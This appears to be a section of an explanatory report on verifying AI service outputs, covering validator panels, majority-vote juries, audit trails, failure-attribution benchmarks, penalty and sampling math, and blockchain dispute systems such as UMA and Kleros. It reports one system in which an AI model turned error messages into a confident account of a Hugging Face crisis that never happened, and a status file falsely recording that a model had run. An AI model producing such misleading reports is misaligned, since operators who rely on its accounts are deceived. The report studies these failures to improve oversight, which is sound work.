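He and Yu's earlier paper, *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, does report an experiment. An AI agent proposes changes to cloud systems, such as deleting old backups or opening a firewall, and a panel of two, four or seven AI validators reviews each one, with larger panels for riskier changes. The validators run on four kinds of model and have different roles, such as security auditor or backup reviewer. A program weights their votes by past reliability, and certain roles can veto a change.

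| Who reviewed the change | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed set of software rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The agent that proposed it | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| A panel running one small model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| The mixed panel | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The mixed panel approved about 2 unsafe changes in 600 trials. The other panel had just as many validators but did slightly worse than the single agent, so the number of validators can't explain the improvement.

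Using different models explains only part of the difference between the panels. The mixed panel included two frontier models, while the other used only a small one, so the comparison also reflects the strength of the models. The validators' roles also mattered a lot. Giving every validator generic instructions raised unsafe approvals to 14.8%. A validator told to protect backups is presumably more likely to notice that a change deletes the last one.

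The 18.5% is also a weak baseline, because it comes from an agent reviewing its own proposal. A fairer comparison would have used one strong, independent reviewer.

This task had checkable answers. The researchers generated 500 scenarios from templates and labelled them with fixed rules, such as whether a change would remove the only usable backup. These results exclude 40 ambiguous scenarios. In the others, the validators had the facts they needed, as a checker with the invoice does.

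The researchers also simulated stronger correlation between the validators' errors. Unsafe approvals rose from 0.1% at a correlation of 0 to 0.8% at 0.5, 2.6% at 0.75 and 8.4% at 1. By this estimate, the panel can withstand moderate correlation.

### When a jury agrees on a wrong answer

In Liu's "jury", models solve each problem without seeing one another's work, and a program picks the most common answer. All the questions came from tests with an answer key. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a jury of four models from different companies got 21 right. One model that answered each problem 32 times got 13 right by majority vote.

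Some of that gain may come from having better models on the panel. When Liu compared panels whose members were equally accurate on average, mixing models still added 12 to 17 percentage points on AIME 2024, but almost nothing on AIME 2025 or GPQA. Liu notes that a vote doesn't beat the best model on the panel if the others are much weaker.

The vote has a limit that Liu calls the *shared-error floor*, which is how often the whole panel gives the same wrong answer. No method based only on agreement can detect these cases. The table gives the results for the four models:

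| Test | All four agree | Right when all four agree | Unanimous and wrong, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 93.5% | 98.5% | 1.4% |
| MATH-500 | 85.0% | 99.5% | 0.4% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) | 53.4% | 92.5% | 4.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 33.3% | 100% | 0% |
| GPQA | 13.1% | 76.9% | 3.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge, up to ten options) | 48.0% | 70.2% | 14.3% |

A unanimous answer was almost certainly right on MATH-500 but wrong nearly a third of the time on MMLU-Pro. Liu describes the floor as near zero on competition mathematics and higher on science, but it was higher on the olympiad problems than on GPQA's science questions.

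The simplest version of Liu's formula for the floor is

floor = s^M × P(all M models err)

Here *M* is the number of models, and *s* is the probability that an erring model gives the most common wrong answer. In the invoice example with gradually varying difficulty, all three models err on 3.57% of invoices. If *s* is 0.8, the floor is 0.8³ × 3.57%, or about 1.8%. Open questions keep *s* low because there are many ways to be wrong. If the panel can only approve or reject, there is one wrong answer and *s* is 1. This is a reason to have each service read the total from the page instead of asking it whether 1840.00 looks right.

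Liu examined all six GPQA questions on which the panel agreed unanimously on an answer that was marked wrong. Two answers were right and differed from the key only in how they were written. In a third case, all four models gave an energy per mole while the key gave it per gram, and the question was arguably at fault. In another, all four made the same mistake in setting up a physics problem and answered 2,500 instead of 3,536.

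Agreement can also save money. Liu tried asking two models first and the other two only when the first pair disagreed. On MATH-500, this was as accurate as always asking all four and took an average of 2.2 calls per problem. On GPQA, the first pair disagreed on 70% of questions, so this saved much less.

### Six bad agents in seven

In classical theory, a group of seven can tolerate up to two Byzantine members. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that groups of seven AI agents stayed reliable with six. However, the paper's "malicious" agents were weaker models answering as well as they could. In the first experiment, the six malicious agents ran GPT-3.5 Turbo and the good one ran GPT-4o mini.

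Each test had only ten questions, which the researchers chose because strong models tended to get them right and weak ones wrong. Even so, in one group that solved school mathematics problems, 63% of the agents' first answers were correct, so the six bad agents must have been right at least 57% of the time.

The researchers then had the group favor the answer with the highest average confidence, and measured confidence in two ways. When they asked the agents how confident they were, a fully connected group got nine of the ten mathematics problems right, but only three of ten questions about whether a request was safe to answer.

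The second method scored perfectly on both sets, although only one agent in seven started with the right answer. It used a small classifier, trained on answers marked right or wrong, to grade answers from the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while answering). A lone correct agent can win if the system has its own evidence of correctness, which the classifier provided here. But a caller usually can't see a commercial model's activations, and a dishonest operator could supply false ones.

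These results don't contradict the classical limit, which has to hold whatever the faulty members do. The weaker models here made ordinary mistakes and weren't instructed to coordinate or fake their confidence.

### Agents that have to negotiate

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) reached a much gloomier conclusion in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, but they tested a different skill. Each agent in their game starts with a random number from 0 to 50. The agents exchange proposals and reasons for up to 50 rounds, and they succeed if all the honest ones settle on a number that one of them started with. No number is better than another, so there is no correct answer.

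Even with no bad agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. The success rate was 67.4% for the larger of two small Qwen models and 15.8% for the smaller one. Larger groups succeeded less often, with a rate of 46.6% for four agents and 33.3% for sixteen. Merely suggesting that bad agents might be present lowered the larger model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

The success rate collapsed when a single Byzantine agent joined eight honest ones, even though the Byzantine agent had to send everyone the same message. It rarely got the group to settle on an invalid number. Most failed runs reached the time limit, which a caller can detect with a timer.

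The agents in this game had to reach agreement by talking to each other. In Liu's jury and in the panel for cloud systems, the models only gave their answers, and ordinary software counted them. Ordinary software could also have solved the version of the game without bad agents in one round, for example by having every agent adopt the lowest starting number. A company that wants several models to read an invoice should therefore keep them from conferring and let a program compare the totals.

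## What can an audit trail show afterwards?

An *audit trail* is a tamper-evident record of requests, answers and circumstances, kept for later inspection. It can show what a service answered and what information the service had. To establish that the answer was wrong, an auditor must compare it with the facts, which may have to come from outside the trail. Suppose the company pays an invoice in March for 1,840.00 euros, and the supplier's April statement lists that invoice at 1,480.00 euros. An auditor who knows neither party has to work out what happened.

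### What the record has to contain

| Item | What the auditor can learn from it |
|---|---|
| The full request, with instructions and schema | Whether the caller asked for the invoice total or the amount still due |
| The exact answer | Whether the service sent 1840.00 or someone changed the figure later |
| Source material, such as the scanned page or a price feed's reply | Whether the model misread a good source or copied a bad one |
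| The model version and the software around it | Which system to test |
| Settings such as the temperature, the seed and the available tools | How to repeat the run |
| The time of each step | Which copper price was current |
| Hand-offs between services, and the results of any checks | Where in a chain the error first appeared |

AGNT2's signed statement covers only part of this list. It includes a fingerprint of the service's software, but if that software sends the page to a model hosted by another company, the fingerprint doesn't change when that company updates the model. The statement also leaves out any data the service received from a price feed.

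Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, measured how much such gaps matter. They collected complete records of 220 failed runs by AI agent systems and then removed parts of them. An AI auditor, which knew the correct final answer, had to name the component responsible and the step where the run went wrong:

| Record | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 66% | 30% |
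| Without general information, such as the agents' configuration | 57% | 23% |
| Without the input to each step | 56% | 19% |
| Without either | 54% | 17% |

Recording inputs matters because an agent that repeats a wrong figure it was given can produce the same output as one that invented it. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) also recommends recording each agent's identity, its hand-offs and any guardrail decisions, with the time and status of every step. A typical run in its tests produced tens to a few hundred entries.

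### How a short hash fixes a long record

On AGNT2's ledger, each 32-byte hash fixes one request or one answer. A *Merkle tree* lets a single hash fix many records. With eight records, it works like this:

1. The record keeper hashes each record, which gives H₁ to H₈.
2. It joins neighboring hashes and hashes each pair, so that H₁₂ is the hash of H₁ and H₂ together.
3. It does the same with the four results, which gives H₁₂₃₄ and H₅₆₇₈.
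4. It hashes those two together and publishes the result, called the *root*.

To prove that the invoice answer was record 3, the record keeper hands over that record with H₄, H₁₂ and H₅₆₇₈. The auditor computes H₃, then H₃₄, then H₁₂₃₄, then the root, and compares the result with the published one. The other seven records stay private. For a million records, the proof needs only 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017) note in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* that such a proof is difficult to fake, because a forger would have to find other data with the same hashes.

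If the record keeper made false entries before computing the root, the root locks them in too. It doesn't reveal calls that nobody logged, and nobody can reconstruct a lost record from its hash.

### Which errors surface within four hours?

Ruan and Zhang require the full messages to stay retrievable for four hours, AGNT2's longest challenge window. That window gives the two parties to a payment channel time to contest its final balance, and isn't based on how long people take to notice a wrong answer.

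Some errors surface quickly. A program may compare the invoice with a purchase order at once, and a trader may see within minutes that a copper price was wrong. Others surface only when the supplier's statement arrives weeks later. Some overpayments may never surface, since a supplier has less reason to complain about being paid too much than too little.

Four hours is a minimum, so AGNT2's data store may keep the messages for longer. Even if it doesn't, the hashes remain on the ledger, and anyone with a copy of the invoice and the answer can still prove that they match the hashes. The company should therefore make its own copies. If only the service has them, it can decide which ones to hand over.

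### Twenty-two silent failures in one system

Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, gives an unusually detailed account of how long errors can go unnoticed. Wu runs a personal assistant built on AI agents, with about 40 scheduled jobs that send summaries and other messages to a phone. Between April 9 and June 2, 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents in which something had failed while all the automatic indicators still reported success. They fall into five classes:

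| Class | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The operating environment behaves unexpectedly | 1 | A text tool on the production computer stopped at an invalid character and disabled a monitoring script for a week |
| The design rests on a false assumption | 4 | A program read a model's output by line number; the model left out a line, and every later field shifted |
| Software hides an error or strips out its cause | 5 | A provider's quota ran out, but the alert said only "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" |
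| A model turns an error into a plausible story | 4 | A digest reported a crisis at the AI platform Hugging Face that never happened |
| Someone skips an operational step, or a diagnostic tool fails unnoticed | 8 | A finished and tested job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule |

The invented crisis began when one malformed character made a request fail, and the error messages ended up in a file that was supposed to contain news for another model. That model wrote a confident analysis of platform trouble. The finished digest looked normal, but a record of the model's inputs would show the error messages.

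The failures stayed silent for between 13 hours and 60 days, so even the shortest lasted more than three times as long as AGNT2's window. In the longest, the operating system was blocking a backup. It also blocked the tools Wu used to investigate, and for weeks the log recorded their empty output as normal. An audit trail therefore has to distinguish "found nothing" from "was not allowed to look". It can also contain false entries, as when a weekly job wrote in its status file that the model had run, although the model call had failed.

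People found about 70% of the failures by reading the output and noticing, for example, that a digest looked shallow. The system's 4,286 unit tests and 827 other checks passed during most of the incidents. Some tests contained the programmer's own wrong assumption about where a file would be. Another 67 checks had been running empty code for months and passing every time. Wu discovered this by deliberately breaking something and seeing that no alarm went off.

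A review of the first 15 incidents found that the existing checks would not have fully caught any of them in advance, but would have given partial warning of two. Wu judged that, with the checks added afterwards, the system would at least half block a repeat of 13 of them.

The study necessarily makes the tests look less effective than they are, because a failure that a test caught never became a silent incident. It also leaves out failures that nobody has noticed yet, so the real delays may be longer. It covers only one system, which had an attentive owner, and a company that processes thousands of invoices a day can't rely on someone reading every answer. Claude, the AI model that helped to build the system, also helped to classify the incidents and drafted the paper.

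### How to judge an answer without an exact replay

An exact replay may be impossible because the provider didn't record the seed or fix the order of its arithmetic. The auditor can still send the same page to the same model 20 times. If 14 runs return 1,840.00, the model has a persistent problem with that page. If only one does, the original error was probably bad luck. But 20 identical answers don't prove that the figure is right. The auditor also can't run this test once the provider has retired the model.

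With a chain of agents, the auditor can also restart the run from a suspicious step and see what changes. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, this raised the share of correctly identified steps from 30.3% to 33.3%.

A verification agent can give an opinion on the recorded page and answer. It may make the same mistakes it would have made before payment, but the auditor has more time and can use a slower model or ask a person about doubtful cases.

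Later events usually give the best evidence, because they don't depend on any model's reading of the page. The supplier's statement shows whether the answer about the invoice was right, and the exchange's official record does the same for the copper price. The auditor still needs the original request to know which exchange and which minute to look up.

### Which service made the mistake?

In a chain of ten services, knowing that the final result is wrong doesn't reveal which service caused the error. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test for this called Who&When, with 184 records of failed runs. It defines the decisive error as the earliest mistake that, if corrected, would have made the run succeed. Three experts spent 84 hours in total labelling the records, and were unsure about 15 to 30% of their own labels.

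Later studies used newer models or other records. *Who Broke the System?* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model for the task. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested recent large models on the 126 shorter runs in Who&When. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,140 much longer runs, averaging 156 steps.

| Records | AI auditor | Right agent | Right step |
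|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, all runs | GPT-4o, best method for each column | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, some of the shorter runs | Qwen with 7 billion weights, after training | 69.0% | 38.1% |
| Who&When, all 126 shorter runs | GPT-5.5 | Not measured | 45.2% |
| The same 126 runs | GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 | Not measured | 45–50% |
| LongRCA Bench | DeepSeek-V4-Flash with a new search method | 51.1% | 24.1% |

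When GPT-4o read a whole record at once, it found the right step in about 13% of the shorter runs, which was worse than guessing. Current models have made real progress but still miss about half. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint accuracy of 77.5%, but on failures that researchers had planted. All these tests also start with a run already known to have failed.

Some of the disagreement is about the labels. When two people independently labelled the same long run in LongRCA Bench, they chose the same step only 40.3% of the time. According to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), a method may also score well just by learning where in a run the labelled mistakes tend to be.

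AI auditors often blame a step that came after the original error. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) found that GPT-5.1 often picked a later check or the submission of the answer. Xia and colleagues found that auditors also often blamed agents that verify others' work, probably because an earlier mistake first becomes visible during verification.

Which service is responsible for an error depends on the rule used. Suppose the extraction service wrongly returns 1840.00, a verification agent approves it, and the company pays. Under LongRCA Bench's rule, the extraction service is responsible because it introduced the error. Under the definition Chen and colleagues use, the verification agent is responsible because its job was to catch such errors and the payment could still have been stopped. A contract that makes the responsible service pay should therefore specify which rule applies.

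A weak AI auditor can still save people time. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), a method that ranks suspicious steps put the right one in its top three in 74.6% of the shorter Who&When runs. On the longer runs, which average 52 steps, it put the right one in its top five about half the time. The results may also be more useful when combined across many runs. In the original Who&When experiments, all three methods correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures overall, even though they made many mistakes on single runs.

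### How many answers to check

If a share *e* of answers is wrong, a random sample of *n* contains at least one wrong answer with probability 1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If 2% are wrong and the auditor checks 200, the probability is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. If the auditor recognizes only half of the wrong answers, the chance of finding at least one falls to 87%.

Finding an error is easier than measuring the error rate. An auditor who finds four errors in 200 answers can conclude only that the true rate is probably between 0.5% and 5%.

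The auditor should draw the sample only after the service has committed to its answers. On AGNT2, the auditor would also have to copy the sampled records within four hours. The judging can wait until the supplier's statement arrives.

### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose a service saves an amount *g* on each call by cutting corners, and its answer is then always wrong. An auditor checks a share *a* of calls and recognizes a wrong answer with probability *s*. With a penalty *P*, the service loses *a* × *s* × *P* per call on average, so cutting corners is unprofitable only if

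P > g / (a·s)

If the service saves 1 cent per call, and the auditor checks 1% of calls and recognizes 80% of wrong answers, the penalty has to exceed 1.25 euros to outweigh the saving. *A Protocol for Trustless Verification Under Uncertainty* (2025) calculates the expected loss in the same way, as the chance of a successful challenge times the service's deposit. It assumes that at least one participant can detect and demonstrate any error, which may not hold for a copper price with no agreed source.

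For AI services, the simple formula gives too low a figure, because careful services also make mistakes and cheap ones are often right. Suppose a careful model gets 1% of invoices wrong and a cheaper one 3%. The penalty now has to make up the saving through that difference of two percentage points:

| Assumption | Minimum penalty | Average cost to a careful service, per call |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting corners always gives a wrong answer, and careful work never does | €1.25 | 0 |
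| The careful model is wrong 1% of the time, the cheap one 3% | €62.50 | 0.5 cents |
| The auditor also condemns 5% of right answers | €66.67 | 3.8 cents |

In the last row, a careful service pays nearly four times as much in penalties as it could save by cutting corners, so it would have to raise its fee or leave the market. Whoever imposes such a penalty should therefore have a person confirm each error first.

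### When checkers stop checking

Auditors can cut corners too. Zhao, Chen and Zhou (2024), in *It Takes Two*, set out the problem, known as the *verifier's dilemma*:

1. If the penalties work, no service cheats.
2. If no service cheats and checking costs money, a checker does best by approving everything without looking.
3. If no checker looks, the penalties no longer work.

They prove that no payment scheme can avoid this if a checker reports only "success" or "fail", honest work always passes, and checking has a cost. Under such a scheme, if the service and the checker are both always honest, one of them has a reason to change its behavior.

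AI services weaken the second condition because even honest ones make mistakes, which gives checkers something to find. If a check costs 5 cents and 2% of answers are wrong, a reward of 2.50 euros per error covers the costs of a checker who catches every error. The dilemma gets worse as services improve, because at an error rate of 0.1% the reward has to be 50 euros.

Truebit, a system Teutsch and Reitwießner designed for checking computations on the Ethereum blockchain, rewards checkers for finding planted errors. The party that solves a task prepares a right and a wrong answer. About once in a thousand tasks, a random draw forces it to submit the wrong one, and a checker who reports the error wins a jackpot. Checkers don't know which tasks contain a forced error, so they have a reason to check them all.

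The jackpot has to pay for about a thousand checks, and the designers estimated that verification would add 500 to 5,000% to the cost of a task. They call the forced errors the system's "Achilles' heel", because anyone who could predict the errors could collect jackpots without checking. *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) proposes replacing the jackpots with a scheme in which every chosen participant must submit a solution.

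A company with its own checkers can do this more cheaply. It can take invoices that a person has already read, change some of the totals and mix them in with the real work. A checker that approves everything will miss the first planted error. A checker that catches 80% of the errors in the answers it reads should find about 40 of 50 planted errors if it reads every answer, and about 20 if it reads only half. The planted errors have to resemble the service's real mistakes.

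The company knows the right totals, so it can grade the checkers itself, but an open network with no trusted party may have nobody who can do this. Zhao and colleagues therefore combine planted tasks with payments that depend on how a checker's report compares with those of other checkers.

### What EU law requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and the organizations using such systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, about 1,100 times as long as AGNT2's minimum.

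These duties don't apply yet. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months, to December 2, 2027. For AI built into regulated products, the date is August 2, 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline also gives 2028 as the year the law takes full effect.

A service that reads suppliers' invoices would not normally count as high-risk, but one that helps a bank assess people's creditworthiness might. Article 12 also doesn't require every log to contain the full request, answer and source. Its most specific requirements are for remote biometric identification, where the log must record the input that led to a match and identify the people who verified the result. A company could comply with the law and still lack what an auditor needs to judge an answer.

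### Storage and privacy

Storage is a serious problem for a whole network but hardly a problem for one company. At AGNT2's design target of 500,000 messages per second, at 2 kilobytes each, the store would take in about 1 gigabyte per second. That is 14 terabytes in four hours and about 16,000 terabytes in six months. Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that existing stores of the kind they need handle only about a hundredth of that flow. A company that keeps 10,000 scanned invoices a month, at 500 kilobytes each, needs 60 gigabytes a year.

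Privacy is harder to protect, because the material that makes a record useful often includes names, bank details and prices. Encrypting the stored text and limiting who can read it reduces the risk. Publishing only hashes also helps, but an outsider can sometimes work out the original text by guessing. There are only a million possible totals below 10,000 euros, to the cent, so an outsider who knows the answer's format can hash every one and see which matches. The service can prevent this by adding a long random number to each record before hashing it. If everyone who has the record later deletes both it and the number, the hash left on the ledger reveals practically nothing.

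It can be difficult to delete something from a system designed to preserve its history. When Zhao and colleagues released the CatchBench data, they removed task descriptions because some contained the authors' contact details, but the descriptions remained accessible in earlier versions of the public repository.

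## Can a blockchain or an arbitration body rule on whether an answer was right?

A blockchain can carry out a ruling, but people or AI models outside it have to make one. Suppose the company has the service's signed answer of 1,840.00 euros, the scanned page and the supplier's April statement, and wants compensation from the extraction service. A program on a blockchain can hold the service's deposit and pay it out once those people or models have decided who should get it.

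### Why the judgment has to come from outside

A *smart contract* is a program on a blockchain that can hold and release money. Every computer in the network runs it, and they must all get the same result to agree on who owns what. A smart contract therefore can't look things up on the web, because two computers that query the same site at different times may get different replies (Kota, 2026, *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*).

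Running a language model inside the contract raises a similar problem. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) contrasts such models, whose output can vary between runs on the same input, with Ethereum's guarantee that a transaction gives identical results wherever and whenever it runs. Fixing the seed and the order of arithmetic could make the model's output repeatable, but not necessarily correct.

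Somebody therefore has to submit the verdict to the contract as data. On blockchains, the mechanism that does this is called an *oracle* (different from a software tester's oracle). The contract can check who submitted the verdict and when, but not whether the verdict is correct.

### What AGNT2 leaves open

AGNT2 has a message for opening a dispute, which names the call, the complainant, the evidence and one of three types of dispute. In a "computational" dispute, the ledger's own rules settle the matter by replay. In a "stale state" dispute, two parties to a payment channel present different balances, and the later one that both signed wins. The third type, "qualitative", would cover the invoice, but Ruan and Zhang leave the procedure for it to later work. At least five things are missing:

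- **A judge.** The paper names no person, committee or model that would rule.
- **A standard.** The schema doesn't say which figure on the page counts as the total, or how large an error has to be.
- **A source of money.** The fee has already left escrow. Each service also puts down a deposit, but the paper doesn't set its size or say whether a lost quality dispute would reduce it.
- **A time limit.** Ruan and Zhang note that quality disputes with longer windows would require more storage.
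- **A price for complaining.** They list the bonds that complainants would post as an open question.

They do suggest that a future judge could consider repeat runs at a lower temperature and the opinions of verification agents as evidence, but both can reproduce the original misreading.

A dispute could affect a service even if nobody ever rules on it. AGNT2 counts all disputes as well as lost ones, and services with a low dispute rate pay lower transaction fees. Unless filing a dispute costs something, a competitor could raise an honest service's fees by filing baseless ones.

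### A standard way to ask for a verdict

Ethereum's *ERC-8004* is a proposed standard for AI agents that deal with strangers. It includes a validation registry. According to IQ.wiki's *ERC-8004*, an agent names a validator and links to the work, and the validator then posts a score from 0 to 100, with an optional link to a report.

The specification's examples of validators include cryptographic proofs, trusted hardware, "trusted judges", and participants who put down a deposit and run the job again. The proofs and the hardware show how the service computed its answer, while a judge could say the total is wrong.

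The version on Ethereum's site for improvement proposals states that the standard "defines only the interface", so it doesn't specify what a score of 80 means, how to choose a competent validator, or what happens to one that is wrong. In *ERC-8004*, a developers' discussion of the proposal, one participant sketches an escrow that could pay out if a group of voters approves the work, a trusted third party repeats it, trusted hardware proves that the job ran, or a deadline passes without an objection from the buyer. The registry could help record such verdicts, but the parties would still have to choose between very different kinds of evidence. Ruan and Zhang described the standard in April 2026 as an early-stage proposal.

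### Answers that stand unless someone objects

The fourth condition is the idea behind an *optimistic oracle*. The best-known one is UMA, which settles bets on Polymarket, a site where people trade shares in the outcomes of events. A "yes" share pays out in full if the event happens and becomes worthless if it doesn't. The main steps are these:

1. Someone proposes an outcome and posts a bond, typically 750 dollars.
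2. During a set period of two hours to two days, anyone can object by posting an equal bond.
3. If nobody objects, the proposed outcome becomes final.
4. If someone does, the question can go to a vote of people who hold UMA's token. They submit sealed votes and reveal them afterwards, which takes two to four days in all. On Polymarket, it takes two objections to trigger a vote.
5. Voters on the losing side forfeit part of their deposit.

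Kota puts the share of proposals that anyone disputes at about 1.5%. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, found 558 disputes in records of 140,582 Polymarket events up to October 2025, or 0.4%. The two figures count different things, but both show that objections are rare. Errors could still be common, because nobody has to check the answers that pass without an objection. Polymarket's traders have a reason to check because they have money at stake. Only the company has a reason to check the invoice total, and it may not notice the error until the supplier's statement arrives in April.

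Most votes concern fairly simple matters. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) classified 3,323 past UMA votes. In 54%, the voters decided that someone had proposed an answer too early, which is often easy to establish from a date.

UMA has since become less open in some respects. OpenZeppelin's *UMA OOReporter Audit* describes a managed version of the oracle, with adjustable bonds, adjustable waiting periods and a list of approved proposers. It connects to the second version of Polymarket's exchange.

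### Contested rulings in 2025 and 2026

Four large markets show what the voters have had to decide:

| Question | Reported size | Point in dispute | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will Ukraine agree to a US mineral deal before April 2025? | $7 million | Whether an agreement existed | Yes |
| Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before July 2025? | Over $200 million | Whether a dark jacket, shirt and trousers make a suit | No |
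| Will the company Strategy sell any bitcoin by May 31, 2026? | $85 million | Whether a sale before the deadline counts if the company disclosed it later | No |
| Is there a permanent peace deal with Iran? | $345 million | Whether an interim agreement can count as "permanent" | None by mid-June 2026 |

The first ruling was factually wrong. Liu and colleagues point out that public evidence showed no qualifying agreement existed. According to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*, a large holder of UMA tokens swayed the vote. Polymarket acknowledged that the result went against its users' expectations but paid no refunds.

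The other three disputes were about what words meant. Everyone could see photographs of Zelenskyy at the NATO summit. In the Iran case, Dina (2026) reports in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* that people disagreed about what "permanent" means. These markets had clearer criteria than most calls to an AI service. Each Polymarket question comes with a written rule for deciding the outcome, and often with a list of sources that count (*Whether Is Not When*, 2026). An invoice schema with a single field called `total` leaves far more room for argument.

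A near-unanimous vote doesn't prove that a ruling is right. The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) reports that 98.6% of the voting power supported "no". Voters who end up in the minority lose money, so a lopsided vote may show only that most voters correctly guessed how the others would vote.

The voters may also have an interest in the result. A *Wall Street Journal* investigation, summarized by The Defiant (2026), found that the ten largest wallets cast more than half of the votes in most disputed Polymarket markets. It also found that at least 60% of active voters had links to Polymarket accounts, and that in about one dispute in five, at least one voter had money on the outcome. *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) reports the same findings. UMA's co-founder, Hart Lambur, rejected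 claims of manipulation in the Zelenskyy case. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) covers a lawsuit alleging that the settlement process is open to manipulation.

Nobody seems to have measured how often UMA's rulings are correct. The rate can't be estimated from four controversies, because people write about the rulings they find outrageous. The Defiant counted more than 1,150 disputed markets in the first months of 2026, more than in all of 2025, and most of them attracted little attention.

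### Juries that earn money by agreeing

Kleros, a system for settling disputes on Ethereum, uses small juries instead of a general vote. Candidates deposit tokens, and software draws jurors from among them at random for each case, with better odds for larger deposits. The jurors read the evidence and vote. Those in the majority share the fees and take part of the minority's deposits. The loser can appeal to a larger jury, usually with twice as many members plus one, so a jury of three grows to seven on the first appeal and fifteen on the second.

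The software rewards agreement because it has no other measure of a good vote. Defenders of this design rely on the idea of a *Schelling point*, an option that people choose without consulting each other because they expect others to choose it too. If the page shows 1,480.00, a juror who can't talk to the others will probably expect them to vote for 1,480.00, so an honest vote is likely to earn the reward.

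That reasoning holds only while the truth is the most obvious thing to agree on. If a juror knows that the other jurors will look only at the first line of the invoice, the profitable vote follows that line. *Market Microstructure for Decentralized Prediction Markets* (2025), a survey, compares such votes to a Keynesian beauty contest, in which judges try to pick the face that the other judges will pick. It also warns that voters may be afraid to vote for the truth when a large holder has publicly backed a wrong answer. At the time of the survey, UMA's five largest wallets controlled 45.6% of the votes, and the largest thirteen had more than the 65% needed to pass a ruling.

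Bribery can make the problem worse, and the bribe may cost nothing. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum, described the *p + epsilon attack* in 2015. Suppose each juror earns 10 tokens (*p*) for voting with the majority and nothing otherwise. The dishonest service publicly promises 11 tokens (*p* plus a small extra, *epsilon*) to every juror who votes that 1,840.00 is correct, but only if the majority votes that it is wrong:

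| Juror's vote | If most jurors vote "wrong" | If most jurors vote "correct" |
|---|---|---|
| "Wrong" (the truth) | 10 | 0 |
| "Correct", without a bribe | 0 | 10 |
| "Correct", with the bribe on offer | 11 | 10 |

With the bribe on offer, "correct" pays more in both columns. If all jurors choose the higher payout, they all vote "correct", so the condition for the bribe isn't met and the service keeps its tokens. The service only needs to show that it could have paid, for example by locking the money in a smart contract.

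Defenders of these systems have several replies:

- **Appeals raise the stakes.** The briber has to make a credible promise to each larger jury. For juries of 3, 7 and 15, that means having 33, 77 and 165 tokens available. But the honest party may also have to pay for each appeal, and for a small claim it would give up first.
- **Jurors can take the money and still rule correctly.** If eight of fifteen jurors vote for the truth and seven accept the bribe, the truth wins and the briber owes 77 tokens. The jurors would have to coordinate this, and each would prefer to be among the seven.
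- **Some jurors are honest anyway.** People may care about their reputation or simply about being right. The table leaves such motives out, but nobody can guarantee how many jurors have them.
- **Corruption would destroy the token's value.** Jurors and voters hold the tokens, so they lose if the public stops trusting the system.

Liu and colleagues object to the last reply, arguing that the loss in token value has no fixed relation to the profit from one corrupt ruling and doesn't compensate the victims. They compared the money at stake in about 3,000 disputed Polymarket markets with UMA voters' deposits. In 24 of the markets, an attacker stood to gain more than the deposit needed to control the vote. If successful attacks push the token's price down, the next attack also becomes cheaper.

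Liu and colleagues propose adding a second level above the vote. Anyone who thinks a ruling is wrong can post a bond and ask a trusted reviewer to look at it. If the reviewer agrees, voters who supported the wrong outcome lose their deposits, and the money goes to the people they harmed. Voters are then no longer rewarded just for agreeing with each other, but the system again depends on an authority that everyone has to trust. The proposal excludes ambiguous questions, which have no correct answer that voters could be punished for missing.

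### Faults that everyone can see but no program can prove

EigenLayer, a system in which people put up deposits to guarantee services on Ethereum, calls some of the cases in between *intersubjective* faults. A 2024 white paper for its EIGEN token defines these as faults that reasonable observers would broadly agree happened, although no contract could prove them. If an oracle reported that a bitcoin was worth one dollar, any trader would recognize the error, but the contract would have only the oracle's report to go on.

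The remedy in that design is to split the token. A challenger creates a new version in which the accused parties' deposits no longer exist. Users and exchanges then decide which version to accept, and if they choose the new one, the old one loses its value. Even a majority of token holders can't block the punishment by voting, because the decision belongs to everyone who uses the token.

This could deter a gross fraud that the public can see. It is useless for the invoice because outsiders haven't seen the page, the company may not want to publish it, and nobody would split a currency over 360 euros. A wrong copper price is a borderline case. Observers could check it against an exchange's records, but only if they agreed on what the request meant.

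### AI models as judges

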